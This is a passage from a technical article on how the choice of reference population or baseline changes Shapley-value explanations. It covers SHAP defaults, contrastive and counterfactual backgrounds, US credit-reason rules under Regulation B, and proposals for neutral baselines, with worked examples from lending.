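In the second row, each woman's share of the comparison rises from 10% to a third, so the value for sex more than triples. If two analysts gave the same centers to the two estimators, more computing time would not remove the difference between their results, though they might blame it on sampling error.

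Hwang and colleagues describe k-means as targeting a different quantity, the Shapley value relative to a compressed background. In that sense, the calculation has no bias. This description is reasonable if the analyst chose the centers because they represent borrowers worth comparing with. But most analysts use k-means to save time and still present the result as a comparison with the customers in their data. For that comparison, the difference between this Shapley value and the one calculated from the full data is bias. It would disappear if every row became its own center, but then k-means would save no time.

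### What software does by default

SHAP's Independent component fills in absent features from a background dataset. According to the documentation, it uses at most 100 rows by default, and if the user supplies more, the package draws a sample of 100. Partition, an alternative component that groups related features, has the same limit.

The documentation says that "about 1, 10, 100, or 1000" rows are normally reasonable choices. For hour of day in the bicycle model, the margin would be ±81 with 10 rows and ±8 with 1,000. With a single row as the only reference point, the value for hour could be well over 100 in either direction.

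For years, SHAP could reduce a user's background dataset without notice. *Improve transparency concerning background samples* (CloseChoice, 2024) proposed showing a warning, but a reviewer replied that subsampling probably occurs in most runs, so a visible warning would be excessive. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released on May 28, 2026, records the reduction in an "INFO" message, which Python programs normally hide by default. Analysts who need more than 100 rows still have to raise the limit themselves.

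Kernel SHAP requires the user to supply a background. The documentation for SHAP's KernelExplainer suggests the whole training set for small problems and a single reference or a k-means summary for larger ones. It does not mention that either substitute may change what the values measure. In an example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a background of 455 rows triggers a warning that the calculation could be slow and a recommendation to use a sample or k-means. The message does not mention the accuracy lost by using fewer rows.

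According to its documentation, SHAP's KernelExplainer separately limits how many coalitions it evaluates, by default to 2d + 2,048 for d features. This covers every coalition of ten features but only about 3% of those for 16. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, it has also given nonzero values to at most ten features by default, so a zero may mean only that a feature was not among those selected.

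For tree models, SHAP's TreeExplainer has an automatic setting, introduced in version 0.47, that computes marginal values if the user supplies background rows. Otherwise, it uses the path-dependent method, which defines the Shapley value differently. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows for the marginal calculation. In the 2024 discussion, one user reported that TreeExplainer reduced every background to 100 rows. CloseChoice replied that it should not do so and asked for a separate bug report. The explainer stores its background data, so an analyst can check how many rows it kept.

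The R package *kernelshap* has a different default. Its manual describes a typical background as 50 to 500 rows. If the user supplies no background and the set of cases to be explained is large enough, the package samples one from those cases. A lender that used this default to explain 1,000 declined applicants would compare each one with other declined applicants. Before version 0.9.1, released in September 2025 (ModelOriented, 2025), setting the package's random seed did not control this sample, so a user could repeat an analysis with the same seed and get different values.

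When the user supplies no baseline, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a cloud service that explains models, computes one from the input data. It uses k-means or k-prototypes, a similar method that also handles categorical features. Such a summary can leave out a small group, as the hiring example shows.

AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* calls the choice of baseline "crucial" and tells users to expect different explanations from different baselines. For a baseline with little information, it suggests the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature. For a more specific question, such as why a college rejected one applicant, it suggests a baseline that represents applicants from a similar demographic background. Users can also give the baseline the applicant's own values for features that nobody can act on, as Sundararajan and Najmi suggested.

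## Choosing the population to compare with

A college applicant who asks "why was I rejected?" usually has a comparison group in mind, such as the applicants who were accepted. Merrick and Taly build on this idea by arguing that the person who needs the explanation should deliberately choose the reference as part of the question. Earlier researchers had looked for a neutral, "informationless" reference.

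Merrick and Taly draw on research in psychology, including Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986), which suggests that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with outcomes they consider normal. What counts as normal can depend on the context and on who is asking, and the comparison has to be relevant to the case. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, they would compare it only with classmates' work that earned an A−, the next grade up.

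Their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", has three steps:

1. Formulate a contrastive question that specifies the references, such as "why did this work get a B+ rather than an A−?"
2. Approximate the Shapley values by drawing references from that group and estimating the values against each one.
3. Explain the result with a few representative comparisons, an average with its confidence interval, or averages for groups of references that give similar values.

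The second and third steps use the single-reference values described earlier. The first step changes what those values are averages of. If the model accepts a share p of all applicants, feature i's value against the whole pool combines its values against the two groups:

$$\phi_i^{\text{all}} = p\,\phi_i^{\text{accepted}} + (1-p)\,\phi_i^{\text{rejected}}$$

A declined applicant who wants to know what set them apart from accepted applicants needs only the Shapley values computed against that group. If the lender rejects most people, values averaged over all applicants can mostly reflect the comparison with other rejected applicants.

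### A rejected borrower at Lending Club

Merrick and Taly tried the procedure on a model that predicts whether a Lending Club borrower will default. They picked a high-income borrower whom the model would reject, with a predicted risk of 0.28, and computed the values against several groups:

| Reference group | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
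|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The number of recently opened accounts has the largest Shapley value in the comparisons with both real groups. Its share of the total falls from about three-quarters to half when the comparison is with accepted applicants, because credit score, income and debt ratio count against the borrower only in that comparison. Merrick and Taly say that without the contrastive question, "we would be misled" into thinking these three features were unimportant for the rejection.

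The formula shows that the zeros come from positive and negative values cancelling out. Accepted applicants make up 20% of the references in the full results (the paper's text gives an acceptance rate of 15%). For the debt ratio to average 0.00 overall and 0.03 against accepted applicants, it must average about −0.01 against rejected ones. The borrower's debt ratio therefore looks bad compared with people who got loans and slightly good compared with people who did not. The cancellation is clearer in Merrick and Taly's groups of similar references, where the debt ratio gets 0.04 against one group, with 24% of the references, but −0.05 and −0.06 against two others that together hold 29%.

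The Shapley values of zero correctly describe how this borrower differs from the average applicant, but they do little to explain why other people got the loan.

Income's Shapley value of 0.02 is puzzling because it means a high earner's income raised the predicted risk. Accepted applicants may earn even more, or the model may respond to income in an unexpected way. The value is consistent with both explanations, so the borrower cannot tell from it whether a higher income would help.

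### The nearest accepted applicants

Accepted applicants can be a varied group, so someone with new accounts and no mortgage may learn little from a comparison with homeowners who have had credit for decades. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes CF-SHAP, a method that gives each rejected applicant a separate background made up of similar applicants whom the model accepted.

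CF-SHAP uses a set of counterfactuals as the background in the marginal rule. A counterfactual is an input close to the explained one for which the model makes the opposite decision, so the reference distribution, D(f, x), depends on both the model and the explained input. In the experiments, this distribution gives equal weight to the 100 nearest training rows with the opposite prediction. To measure distance, the researchers replace each feature value with its quantile, the share of training rows at or below it, and add up the differences between two rows' quantiles. This puts differences in income and years of employment on the same scale.

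They also report a direction for each feature, which they call the derived trend:

$$\tau_i = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D(f,\,x)}[R_i] - x_i\right)$$

A feature's direction is +1 if its average value among the neighbors is higher than the applicant's value, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal. Albini and colleagues show why the direction is needed with two rejected inputs that have similar Shapley values. The leading feature has to decrease for one input to be accepted and increase for the other.

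When the background is tailored to each applicant, two applicants' values for income are no longer comparable, because each is measured against a different group. Linearity across models also fails. The nearest accepted applicants under one model may be rejected under another, so the CF-SHAP values for a sum of two models need not equal the sums of their separate values. Albini and colleagues accept this as a necessary consequence of personal comparisons.

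### Scoring an explanation by the effort it saves

To test the method, Albini and colleagues measure how cheaply a person could reverse the decision by following the explanation. They call this "counterfactual-ability". The calculation assumes that a rejected person:

- changes only features whose Shapley values count against them
- changes at most the k features with the largest such values
- moves each one in the direction of its trend
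- divides the effort among them in fixed proportions, either at random or according to the Shapley values.

With the sign that matches this description, the possible changes form a line in quantiles:

$$Q_i(x') = Q_i(x) + \lambda\, r_i\, \tau_i\quad\text{for each of the top } k \text{ features}$$

Q gives a value's quantile, rᵢ is the share of effort applied to feature i, and λ is the total effort. The calculation increases λ until the model accepts the new record. A smaller total change in quantiles means higher counterfactual-ability.

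The applicant in the original loan example had an income of $40,000, three years of employment and a shortfall of 14 points. Given an explanation that named only income, this applicant would aim for $68,000. Given one that named only employment, the applicant would aim for 6.5 years. Suppose 30% of people have incomes between $40,000 and $68,000, and 20% have between three and 6.5 years of employment. The income explanation then scores 0.30 and the employment explanation 0.20, which is better because lower scores are preferred.

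Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on three datasets: home equity credit lines (HELOC), Lending Club loans and wine quality. On each dataset, they used up to 4,000 test cases with the unfavorable prediction to compare CF-SHAP with SHAP using three fixed backgrounds: the whole training set, the rows with the opposite label and the rows with the opposite prediction. They reported the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

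They report that CF-SHAP beat the fixed backgrounds on all three datasets, and generally by more when people could change more features. It also tended to lead to more plausible records, meaning ones closer to real rows. A more detailed comparison with the toughest rival, all rows with the opposite prediction, gives a less uniform picture:

| Neighbors | HELOC, 1 feature | HELOC, 3 features | Lending Club, 1 feature | Lending Club, 3 features | Wine, 1 feature | Wine, 3 features |
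|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −18.1 | −28.0 | −5.0 | −0.4 | 8.2 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 7.0 | −14.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 17.8 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.3 | −7.8 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −26.6 |

With 100 neighbors, CF-SHAP trailed on both credit datasets when people changed a single feature. When they changed three, it led by a modest 6.3 points on HELOC. If there were no ties, that lead means CF-SHAP required smaller changes for about 53% of people and larger changes for 47%.

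### Does the measure favor the method?

The test gives better scores to explanations that lead to acceptance by a short route, and CF-SHAP builds its background from accepted people a short distance away. In the main results, both distances are measured as the sum of quantile differences. Albini and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test using straight-line distance in quantiles to measure the route, but the two measures are closely related.

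Besides their backgrounds, the explanations differ in how they set the direction in which each feature should change. CF-SHAP derives a trend for each person, while the other methods use one direction per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. If a moderate value is best, a single direction will be wrong for people on one side of it, and the test may then find no route to acceptance. The derived trend isn't limited by definition to near neighbors, so the researchers could have isolated the effect of the background by computing the trend for the other backgrounds too.

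These design choices do not guarantee better results. A single nearest neighbor fits the measure most closely, yet it gave the worst results on both credit datasets. Albini and colleagues suggest that too few points describe the model's decision boundary poorly. The personal directions may also have hurt CF-SHAP in some cases. The wine data have only 3,428 training rows, so 1,000 neighbors must include a large share of the rows with the favorable prediction, and the two backgrounds overlap heavily. CF-SHAP still trailed by 26.6 points with three features, and the different directions are a likely reason.

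The experiment is therefore good evidence that using the neighbors and directions together often helps a simulated person who changes several features, but weaker evidence that the neighbors are responsible. No human took part, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to predict how people will use an explanation. The simulated person can also change one feature without affecting others, whereas a real borrower who changes jobs for a higher income resets their years with the current employer.

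### Two comparison groups in US credit rules

Lenders have official guidance on comparison groups, though it does not mention Shapley values. It appears in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on Regulation B, the rule that entitles declined applicants to specific reasons for the decision. For credit scoring systems, *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways to select those reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. The average can come from applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or from all applicants. Lenders may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

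For a traditional scorecard, these differences are Shapley values. A scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, f(x) = Σ gᵢ(xᵢ). As in a linear model, the other factors cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(R_i)]$$

which is the applicant's score on the factor minus the group's average. The two methods in the commentary therefore produce marginal Shapley values for two background datasets.

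The two can lead to different explanations of the same decision. The lender in the loan example gives 0.5 points per $1,000 of income and 4 points per year of employment. Suppose the pass mark is 46 and the lender has received five applications.

| Applicant | Income points | Employment points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, 3 years (declined) | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| $60,000, 4 years | 30 | 16 | 46 |
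| $64,000, 4 years | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| $20,000, 14 years | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| $16,000, 15 years | 8 | 60 | 68 |

The second and third applicants are the ones at or slightly above the pass mark. These are the declined applicant's differences from each group's averages:

| Comparison group | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| At or slightly above the pass mark | −11 | −4 |
| All applicants | 0 | −20 |
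| All accepted applicants | 0 | −25 |

Income is the main reason under the first method in the commentary, and employment is the main reason under the second. Both are acceptable according to the commentary. The last row uses the kind of comparison group that Merrick and Taly used for Lending Club. Its result agrees here with the comparison to all applicants because two of the accepted applicants have been employed for a very long time.

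Applicants who barely pass have scores close to the declined applicant's, but their records may be very different. Someone with an income of $12,000 and ten years of employment also scores 46. If everyone near the pass mark had that record, the declined applicant would be 14 points ahead on income and 28 behind on employment. CF-SHAP instead selects people with similar features, who may score well above the pass mark. The question "Why was I declined when others were accepted?" could therefore refer to at least three groups: everyone who passed, those who barely passed, and those who passed and resemble the applicant. A lender could also match the group to the applicant on features that nobody can change, such as age, and those features would then get Shapley values of zero.

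The choice affects the letter because lenders usually report only the leading factors. The CFPB's commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also forbids leaving out any principal reason. The comparison group can change which factors are principal, but the comments on reasons do not require the letter to name that group. The letter also does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. It may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Albini and colleagues consider that direction essential for someone who wants to reapply.

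In a model with interactions, such as a set of decision trees, income has no score of its own, so the commentary's instruction to compare scores factor by factor does not directly apply. Marginal Shapley values extend the scorecard calculation to such models, but other methods could too, and the commentary does not say which ones count as substantially similar.

The commentary to Regulation B still contained both methods for selecting reasons after amendments to the regulation took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB issued the amendments in a final rule on April 22. According to the US Government Accountability Office, they cover disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes the same changes, including the removal of the "effects test", under which a policy could be discriminatory because of its results.

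Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued over the amendments in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. The suit concerns the three amended protections, which are separate from the method for selecting reasons.

### From a contrast to advice

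Even when the comparison group is well chosen, a Shapley value is not a recommendation. Albini and colleagues cite *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, for the objection that these values offer no explicit guidance on how a person might change their behavior. A reader can easily mistake "income accounts for half the gap" for a claim that a higher income would close half of it.

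Even when the references are exactly the people the applicant asked about, Shapley values can mislead the applicant about what to change. For example, a lender declines anybody who has a low income or a recent default, and its model returns 1 for "decline". The applicant has both problems, and none of the references has either. Whichever problem comes first in the order raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. These values describe the contrast with the references accurately, but solving only one problem would leave the output at 1 rather than lower it by 0.5.

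Albini and colleagues respond by adding the derived trends, which show the direction of a change but not how far to go or whether one change is enough. Opposite directions can also cancel out. If an applicant earns $40,000, and half of the accepted neighbors earn $20,000 and half earn $60,000, the trend for income is 0. To give advice, the lender still has to run the model on the proposed record and see whether it passes.

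Bilodeau and colleagues extend the criticism with an impossibility result about inferring a model's behavior from attributions. According to Sarpong and Commey, it shows that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness (another name for efficiency) and a criterion of faithfulness to the model at once. They conclude that methods will inevitably disagree, and that choosing a method means choosing which properties to keep.

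A model with one feature, though far simpler than the theorem, shows why completeness can conceal behavior. Efficiency then assigns the whole difference f(x) − f(r) to that feature, whatever else the attribution method does. Take the reference r = 0, the explained value x = 2 and two models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Output at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(z) = z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
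| g(z) = 3z up to z = 1, then 4 − z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The attributions are identical, but raising the feature increases the output of f and decreases that of g, so one cannot tell from the attribution which way the output will move. Adding background rows does not solve this in general, because the attribution still depends only on f(x) and the average output over the references.

A closer reference can reveal each function's direction near x. With r = 1.9, the attribution is 0.1 for f and −0.1 for g. This partly supports the idea behind CF-SHAP, but its references have to lie on the other side of the decision boundary. For a clearly rejected applicant, they may be far away, and the model's output could rise and fall in between.

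Defenders of contrastive explanations can therefore accept the impossibility result and claim only that a Shapley value divides the gap between one prediction and a stated set of others, not that it predicts the effect of a new change. Someone who wants to know how an income of $50,000 would change the prediction can change that one entry and run the model again.

### Stating the comparison

If the meaning of a Shapley value depends on the comparison, readers need to know what the comparison was. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Otherwise, Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence "the correct behaviour".

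Their 2026 survey proposes a checklist of ten items for studies that report attributions. Four of them bear directly on the reference:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | The model and the exact number being explained, such as a probability or a score |
| Reference | The single baseline, or the reference distribution and the number of samples from it |
| Value function | Marginal, conditional, single-reference or another rule for absent features |
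| Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and estimates of the variance |

The checklist also includes the definition and grouping of features, and known problems in the setting. Sarpong and Commey use the same information to investigate disagreements between methods. Before concluding that two methods truly conflict, an analyst should confirm that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, and finally measure each one's approximation error.

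One worked example is a report on a credit-risk model with 14 features. It uses marginal values from TreeSHAP, with 1,000 reference samples from the training distribution, and gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. Under approximation, it lists an exact computation with "no sampling error". That is true for the 1,000 chosen rows, but the stated reference is the whole training distribution, so the report should also include a margin of error for the choice of rows.

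Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an established standard. It would let a reader identify the reference, but it has no separate item for the question that led the analyst to choose it. For the Lending Club borrower, a report could say that the values explain why the model predicted a default risk of 0.28 when the average among accepted applicants was 0.05. It should also define "accepted", because a stricter cutoff would leave a safer group and a larger gap to explain.

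## Arguments for one neutral reference

If changing the comparison group changes the reasons for a decision, a lender can pick the group that produces the reasons it prefers. Several researchers have therefore looked for a neutral reference that would leave nothing to choose. Their argument has three steps:

1. A feature is absent when the model has no information about it.
2. A model with no information has a definite output, such as even odds for every class.
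3. The reference should therefore produce that output.

With a neutral reference, the Shapley values would add up to the prediction minus a meaningful level, instead of the prediction minus the model's output for a row of zeros.

### What a model outputs when it knows nothing

An input that looks blank can still carry information for a model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a health model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A zero for blood sugar would then signal an emergency, not a missing measurement.

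*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) points out that an input can be uninformative to a person but informative to a model. A black image, for example, gives a person no information but is decisive evidence for a model that separates black images from white ones. Tan argues that a reference should be uninformative to the model and measures this by the model's output, which avoids guessing which input values look blank.

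It is still unclear what the model's output at a neutral reference should be. For a model that predicts default, the candidates include the lender's cutoff, even odds, and the model's average prediction. In the credit-card study by Nair and colleagues, customer A's predicted risk of 29.4% was slightly above the 25% cutoff but well below even odds. A's Shapley values would sum to a positive number if measured from the cutoff, which is consistent with declining A, but to a negative number if measured from even odds, which would make A's record look reassuring.

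Someone who knew nothing about a borrower would not normally put the risk of default at 50%. In the Give Me Some Credit data, 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind, so 6.7% would be a better guess. Giving every class the same probability also makes the risk depend on how the modeller divides the classes. The probability of default is 1/2 if the classes are "repays" and "defaults", but 2/3 if the modeller splits default into "early" and "late".

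The last step of the argument also has a gap. Even if a model with no information must give a neutral output, a model can also give one when strong pieces of evidence cancel out. In the original loan example, an applicant with an income of $12,000 and ten years of employment scored exactly the pass mark of 46 because the low income offset the long employment.

### A point on the decision boundary

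Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, define neutrality by how people use the model. An output is neutral if the decision depends on whether the prediction falls above or below it. The lender's cutoff is neutral in this sense, and the reference should be an input whose prediction equals that cutoff.

Infinitely many inputs usually meet this condition, so Izzo and colleagues add a rule for treating the features alike. For a model in which each feature always pushes the output in one direction, the rule works as follows:

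1. Pick a fraction p between 0 and 1.
2. Set every feature that raises the output to its p-quantile, the value that a share p of the data does not exceed.
3. Set every feature that lowers the output to its (1 − p)-quantile.
4. Increase p from 0 until the output reaches the neutral level.

The output is lowest at p = 0 and highest at p = 1. If the model and the quantiles are continuous, the output must therefore reach the neutral level at some p in between, so a suitable reference exists. This proof does not apply to yes/no features or counts such as past-due accounts, because their quantiles jump from one value to the next.

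Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly across incomes from $20,000 to $100,000 and across employment from 0 to 10 years. The score is 0.5 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 4 × years. Both features raise the score, so they move up together. At p = 0.45 they reach $56,000 and 4.5 years, which give a score of 28 + 18 = 46. For the declined applicant with $40,000 and 3 years, the Shapley values are then −8 for income and −6 for employment.

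If employment ranged from 0 to 20 years instead, the search would stop at p = 0.3, with an income of $44,000 and 6 years of employment. Income would get −2 and employment −12. The main reason for the decline would change because other people had worked longer, even though the model, the applicant and the pass mark stayed the same.

For neural networks with several layers, Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small model and work backwards from the output. This produces a separate baseline for each unit in a rearranged version of the first hidden layer, so the reference is no longer one complete record that a reviewer could look up. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

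The tests used 100 synthetic datasets and credit-card data with 29,351 clients, with 0.5 as the neutral output. As more features were replaced with baseline values, only the neutral baseline moved the model's output steadily towards a log odds of zero on all the data. It was bound to end at zero because it was built to give an output of 0.5, which has a log odds of zero.

A second test, less tied to the definition, replaced each case's most important features with averages, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. On the credit data, accuracy fell most when the features were chosen using the neutral baseline, but on the synthetic data the ordinary data distribution did better. The credit test used a balanced subsample of about 300 clients, so this is weak evidence for preferring one reference everywhere.

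### Even odds for every class

With more than two classes, there is no single cutoff. Tan instead looks for an input that makes the model as uncertain as possible, using entropy as the measure of uncertainty:

$$b=\arg\max_x\left(-\sum_{c} p_c(x)\log p_c(x)\right)$$

Here p_c(x) is the probability the model gives to class c. The sum is largest when all classes are equally likely, which for ten digits means 10% each. Tan proposed this baseline for Integrated Gradients, but one could use the same input as a reference for Shapley values.

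In one test, Tan generated tables in which only some features determined the label, so a good explanation should credit only those. Among baselines with the same value for every feature, the ones that gave the best attributions were close to those with the highest entropy. Results were similar for networks that recognize handwritten digits, although Tan had no known answers for these and used a consensus of several explanation methods instead. A baseline of zero worked well only for networks whose entropy peaked near zero.

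Martino and Tschiatschek's *FRInGe* (2026) also aims for equal probabilities, but starts from the image being explained. The method changes the image in small steps until the model's probabilities are close to equal, and adds up the model's gradients along the way. If the steps stop short of the target, as they may, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the original image and its output at the point reached. Martino and Tschiatschek call the reference "problem-dependent" and suggest that the target could instead be equal probabilities for two chosen classes. This makes the method more flexible, but it no longer uses one reference for every question.

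### Values that simplify the explanation

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define absence using the whole game, not just one output. They consider a set of baseline values good if it leaves as few large Harsanyi dividends (the amounts that the Shapley value divides) as possible.

Their example is the model f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), with the explained input (3, 4) and an output of w.

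| Baseline | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | w | 0.5w | 0.5w |
| (1, 1) | 2w | −2w | −w | w | −w | 0 |

With the baseline (2, 3), the game has one dividend, w, which the two features share. With the baseline (1, 1), it has four: 2w for the empty coalition, −4w and −3w for the single features, and 6w for the pair. Ren and colleagues call the second baseline incorrect because it turns one interaction into several effects.

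The simpler account is easier to read, but (1, 1) might be a real customer whom someone wants to compare with this one. The values −w and 0 correctly divide the difference between the model's outputs for the two customers.

Counting all the dividends takes too long for large inputs, so the method searches for baseline values that weaken the effects of small coalitions. On 100 artificial functions, it found at least 98% of the correct baseline values. On another artificial dataset, all its Shapley values were correct, compared with 83% for a zero baseline, 73% for a mean baseline and 34% for Kernel SHAP. But the researchers derived the correct answers from the same principle of fewest effects, so the tests show that the search works without showing that the principle defines absence correctly.

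On census data, different starting points led to similar baseline values for all but a few features, which had more than one solution. The resulting explanations attributed more influence to occupation than to marital status, which Ren and colleagues call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". Life experience is a reason to believe that occupation affects income, but not that this network relies on occupation.

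For models that can be written as sums of products, *QuadraSHAP* describes another neutral rule, which drops each absent feature from the products. The result may be a value that the model doesn't output for any possible input. For example, the model x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁), with two yes/no features, never outputs more than 1, but dropping both features gives 1 + 1 = 2. The supposedly neutral output also depends on how someone writes the formula, since dropping both features from the equivalent 1 − x₁ + x₁x₂ gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

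### Real rows with average predictions

In a working paper dated July 13, 2026, Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes a neutral background made of real rows. The "canonical" question, in this account, is why the model gave this output rather than its average one. The background should then consist of rows whose own predictions are close to that average. For a model with a single output, the procedure is:

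1. Calculate the average prediction, f₀.
2. Take a fixed number of rows, such as 100, with predictions nearest f₀.
3. Slide this window of predictions up or down until the selected rows' average is as close to f₀ as possible.
4. Give these rows to SHAP as the background dataset.

Hentschel illustrates the idea with the model

$$f(x)=(x_1-1)^2+x_2$$

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is the variance of x₁ plus the squared distance of its mean from 1, or 1 + 1 = 2. The average of x₂ is 0, so the mean prediction is 2. The mean input (0, 0), however, gets a prediction of (0 − 1)² + 0 = 1. Using the mean input as the reference would divide the gap between a prediction and 1, not between the prediction and its average.

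As with a scorecard, each feature's Shapley value is its own term minus the background's average for that term:

$$\phi_1=(x_1-1)^2-\mathbb{E}[(R_1-1)^2],\qquad \phi_2=x_2-\mathbb{E}[R_2]$$

Hentschel computed these values for a million inputs and averaged them:

| Background | Average prediction | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input (0, 0) | 1.000 | 1.066 | −0.004 | 1.062 |
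| One constructed neutral point | 2.000 | 1.684 | −1.622 | 0.062 |
| 100 random rows | 2.175 | −0.153 | 0.040 | −0.113 |
| 100 simulated neutral rows | 2.000 | 0.596 | −0.534 | 0.062 |
| 101 observed neutral rows | 2.000 | 0.621 | −0.559 | 0.062 |

By efficiency, each row should sum to the average prediction for the explained inputs minus the average prediction for the background. Every row implies an average of about 2.06 for the explained inputs, not the theoretical 2. With a million independent draws, the standard error would be about 0.003, so chance does not explain the difference. The explained inputs apparently did not quite follow the stated distribution. This discrepancy shifts the values for x₁ by the same amount in every row, so it does not affect the comparison between backgrounds.

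The observed neutral rows gave nearly the same values as the simulated ones, which Hentschel generated from the true distribution. This supports the claim that one can approximate the neutral population without modeling how the features are distributed.

### Four neutral references, four explanations

The same example shows how little neutrality settles. Consider somebody at the mean input (0, 0), with a prediction of 1. All the following references have an average prediction of 2, so each set of values must sum to −1:

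| Reference | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | −1 | 0 |
| Hentschel's observed neutral rows | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| The point (1.618, 1.618) | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| The point (−0.618, −0.618) | −1.62 | 0.62 |

The values for the neutral rows come from the averages implied by Hentschel's table, and the others follow from the formulas. Measured against the whole population, x₁ accounts for the entire shortfall, but against the neutral rows, x₂ accounts for more of it than x₁ does, even though this person's x₂ is exactly average. This happens because neutral rows tend to have a high x₂, since a row with an ordinary x₁ reaches a prediction of 2 only if its x₂ is high.

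The two points show the problem of multiple neutral inputs. The two features are equal at each point, so both points lie on the line of equal quantiles that the method of Izzo and colleagues would search if both features raised the output. Their method assumes that the output moves in only one direction as each feature increases, which is not true of this model. The published averages fit the point (1.618, 1.618), where both features are near the 95th percentile. At the other point, both features are near the 27th percentile, and the signs of the Shapley values reverse.

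Hentschel accepts that there is usually no single neutral input and gives this as the reason for averaging over many real ones. But a neutral background, as Hentschel points out, fixes only v(none), the value of the empty coalition. That is one of the three coalition values that depend on the reference when there are two features, and one of 1,048,575 when there are twenty.

The whole population also has the required average prediction, so preferring the neutral rows needs another justification. Hentschel argues that the population includes references whose predictions are far above or below the average, while each neutral row's prediction is close to it. Every comparison with a neutral row therefore divides nearly the same gap between predictions. This makes the single-reference values easier to compare, but they can still cancel when averaged. The two neutral points above give values with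 opposite signs for each feature, and those values average −0.5 for each.

Hybrid inputs can also be unrealistic, even when every background row is real. Hentschel treats this as a separate choice between marginal and conditional values. That reply is consistent, but the user still has to make that choice on grounds other than neutrality.

A model may also have few predictions near its average. The men-only hiring model outputs only 0 or 1, and its average is 0.9. The nearest predictions are all 1, so a small neutral background would contain only men, and sex would get a value of zero. When few rows are near the neutral level, Hentschel advises widening the range and reporting the remaining gap. Here the range would include no women until it was wide enough to include everyone.

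### Repeatable explanations of digits

Hentschel's second experiment used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and a neural network that classified 98% of the test images correctly. The explained output was a list of ten centered scores, one per digit. Each centered score was the network's raw score for that digit minus the average of all ten raw scores. A neutral background has to match the average of the whole list at once.

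| Background | Distance from neutral | Change between repeated backgrounds | Shared top-ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean image | 0.83 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 random images | 0.27 | 9.8% | 92% |
| 100 simulated neutral images | 0.28 | 7.2% | 93% |
| 100 observed neutral images | 0.16 | 0% | 100% |

The third column gives the typical change in an attribution as a percentage of its typical size. Hentschel drew the random and simulated backgrounds 1,000 times each, keeping the network, the explained images and the sampled coalitions the same. The random backgrounds therefore caused all the variation in their row.

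The procedure selects images for neutrality, and the ones it selected were the closest to neutral, though not exactly neutral. They also gave the same explanation every time, but so did the black image, which was farthest from neutral. The result does not show how much the explanation would change with a new training sample, an uncertainty that Hentschel notes.

### The scale and the population

The average prediction depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model gives two people probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. Their odds are 1 and 9, so their log odds are 0 and log 9. The average of the log odds is log 3, which corresponds to odds of 3 and a probability of 0.75.

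A person with a predicted probability of 0.72 is therefore above neutral on the probability scale and below it on the log-odds scale. Their Shapley values would have a positive sum on the probability scale and a negative sum on the log-odds scale. The selected background rows could also differ.

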